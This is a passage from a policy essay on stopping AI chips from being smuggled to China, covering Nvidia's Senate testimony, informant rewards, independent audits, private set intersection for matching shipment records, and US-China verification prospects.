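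In the same statement, Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planning to. That may well be true, but it could also be true of a company that asked its customers very little. When senators asked how the chips had reached China, he answered, "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

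Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of "a willful blindness to the crossroads of national security and his chips." After hearing Nvidia's general counsel, Mast said the company's controls had probably been suited to a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, accused Huang of raising profits for years by putting national security at risk. Bill Huizenga, who led the Chip Security Act in the House, said that some in the industry claimed not to know about smuggling but that the diversion problem was still unsolved (ZDNet Korea).

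Trade groups, by contrast, complain that a tracking mandate from Congress would discourage export deals of every kind and give Chinese competitors more of the world market.

The critics have not shown that Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers, and Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But he also testified that Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. This weakens Megaspeed's claim that inspections cleared it, because the blocked inspections provide no evidence either way. Huang also said he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. That doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it is a good reason for someone outside Nvidia to check its largest customers.

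### Liability

Governments could make ignorance less profitable by fining sellers without having to prove what the sellers knew. That would also punish careful sellers who were deceived, so a fairer rule might fine only those who skipped specified checks.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion. A company that does not look for signs has none to report, so requiring companies to submit ordinary sales records would probably produce more information than requiring them to report suspicions. BIS would then decide which sales looked suspicious.

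Severe penalties can also discourage sellers from coming forward. TSMC reported the Huawei chips, but the case might still cost it more than $1 billion, according to PC Gamer. If another supplier finds a suspicious sale in its old files and would pay only slightly less for reporting it than for being caught, it may prefer to let the five-year retention period run out.

### Rewards for informants

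Employees can reveal export violations that their employer would prefer not to know about. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report such violations to BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill on 22 April, the last House action listed in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), and the full House is not known to have voted.

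The chip smuggling bill that the US Senate passed would give an informant 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collected, and would forbid employers to retaliate (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The House version would let people who are not US citizens claim a reward, but only if the fine collected was more than $1 million (PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Opening the rewards to foreigners matters because the people who repack servers for China are often in South-East Asia.

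The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. That programme has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in the past decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, although the SEC might have discovered some of those frauds anyway. Fines are also harder to collect from chip smugglers than from listed American companies. A $20 million fine would earn the informant $2 million to $6 million if BIS collected it, but nothing if the smuggler was a front company in Bangkok that had already closed its bank account.

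Rewards would therefore work best against suppliers with assets in the United States, whose staff are also likely to have seen the sales files. They would help less if BIS lacks investigators rather than tips. Dozens of chip investigations that already had leads had nearly stopped in 2025, according to unnamed sources cited by CBS News.

### Audits by outsiders

Sellers may accept an outside auditor more readily than a government inspector, since an auditor can read a customer list and report only the problems. But the auditor needs to be independent of the sale. Supermicro's own compliance team allegedly counted dummy servers, and in the Taiwanese case prosecutors say sales managers for the companies involved helped an unsuitable buyer pass its inspection.

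Exporters could pay into a common fund for audits, and BIS or an international inspectorate could assign the auditors. Auditors would then not lose work for reporting an important customer. Nobody has published a trial of such audits for AI chips, so the argument for them rests on the poor results of sellers' own checks.

Auditors also need a way to penalize buyers who refuse them entry. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, and a supplier of scarce chips can cut off a buyer faster than most courts can enforce a penalty. The threat is weaker against a buyer that already has all the chips it wants.

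### Comparing records without revealing them

A company may agree to let inspectors learn whether two lists match but refuse to hand over its own list. It could try hashing each entry first. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. Working back from the string to the text is impractical. A chipmaker and a data centre could each hash their serial numbers, exchange the results and look for matches.

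Hashing alone does not hide serial numbers, because they are easy to guess. A ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values. A single gaming graphics card can hash billions of guesses a second, so whoever receives the hashed list could try every number in seconds and see which ones are on it. Longer serial numbers help only a little if they follow a pattern, such as a factory code, a date and a running count.

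The two companies could mix a secret key into each hash so that outsiders can't guess the records behind it. But both companies need the same key to get matching hashes, so each could still work out the other's list by guessing. They could instead send the keyed hashes to a referee who doesn't have the key, which keeps both lists private unless one company gives the referee the key.

A method called private set intersection avoids the shared key. Suppose an inspectorate holds the suppliers' list of chips shipped to a country, and the country holds a list of the chips it has:

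1. Both use the same public hash function to turn each serial number into a large number.
2. The inspectorate locks each number on its list with its own secret key and sends the list to the country.
3. The country adds a second lock with a different secret key, and returns the list in the same order.
4. The country locks its own list with its key, shuffles it and sends it too.
5. The inspectorate adds its lock to the country's list, so every entry on both lists now has both locks.
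6. The inspectorate looks for entries that appear on both lists.

This works because the order of the locks makes no difference. To lock a number, each side raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. For example, suppose the prime is 23, the inspectorate's secret power is 3, the country's is 5, and a serial number hashes to 2. The inspectorate gets 2³ = 8, and the country then gets 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16. In the other order, 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9, and 9³ = 729 also leaves 16. A serial number that hashes to 7 becomes 14 in either order, so it doesn't match the first. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on curves, so that nobody can work out the secret powers.

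Neither side can test guesses against the other's locked list without the other's key. The inspectorate learns which of the chips reported by suppliers are missing from the country's list, and how many chips that list contains. The country learns only how many chips the suppliers reported, so it can't adjust its account to fit the evidence, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing in July 1995.

A dishonest country could still pad its list with guessed serial numbers, so inspectors would have to hold it to the number of chips it had declared and ask to see a random sample of them. The basic method also assumes that both sides follow the steps, so a treaty would need further cryptographic proofs that each had used the same key throughout. A single mistyped digit would make an honest entry fail to match. Somebody has to read an entry to resolve a mismatch, but if 950 of 1,000 entries match, the supplier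 needs to reveal only the other 50.

The method protects commercial secrets, which should make honest companies more willing to share their records, but it can't ensure that those records are accurate. An ordinary computer can process a million entries in minutes. No government is known to use the method for AI chips.

### Would rival states believe each other's records?

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about verification. In May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI," according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, China's state news agency announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*,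 2026).

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of these statements mentions verification or records of chip sales. The next talks were still due on 17 November, and public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

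Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the dialogue. He is probably right, but this would also exclude the chip suppliers' records from the dialogue.

China is not known to have said whether it would accept American and Taiwanese companies' records as evidence, but it would have reasons to object. Nvidia has promised to share information with Washington, and if an American supplier overstated its deliveries, China would be unable to explain the gap in its accounts. Beijing also claims Taiwan, so it would presumably reject a report from Taiwan's government. It might accept TSMC's commercial records if the company sent them directly to an international body. Chinese officials could check the figures against their own customs data and buyers' files.

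Smuggled chips would be especially awkward to declare. Selling them is legal inside China, but listing them in a Chinese declaration would help American prosecutors find the middlemen. China would be much more likely to declare these chips if the agreement barred prosecutors from using the data, but Congress would probably dislike an amnesty for smugglers.

Foreign inspectors would have at least as much trouble with Chinese makers' records. A seller's record is useful because the seller has its own interests. If the Chinese government wanted to hide chips that Huawei had sold to a Chinese data centre, it could pressure both companies, and their matching reports would prove little.

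Inspectors would do better with records from companies in third countries, such as the Dutch and Japanese firms that make chipmaking equipment. Those firms can say which machines they sold to Chinese factories, and inspectors can use that to help estimate how many chips the factories can make. The Match Act, another bill before Congress, would push the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of this equipment, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The act could slow Chinese production but would also encourage China to build its own machines, which wouldn't appear in foreign firms' sales records.

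Serial numbers are hard to hide because they are predictable, and inspectors could also use that predictability to estimate how many chips a maker has produced. If the maker numbers its chips from 1 upwards and inspectors see a random sample of *k* chips, of which the highest number is *m*, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. With 19 chips and a highest number of 760,000, the estimate is about 800,000. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way during the Second World War. A maker can defeat the method by skipping or scrambling numbers, so an agreement would have to require consecutive numbering from the start.
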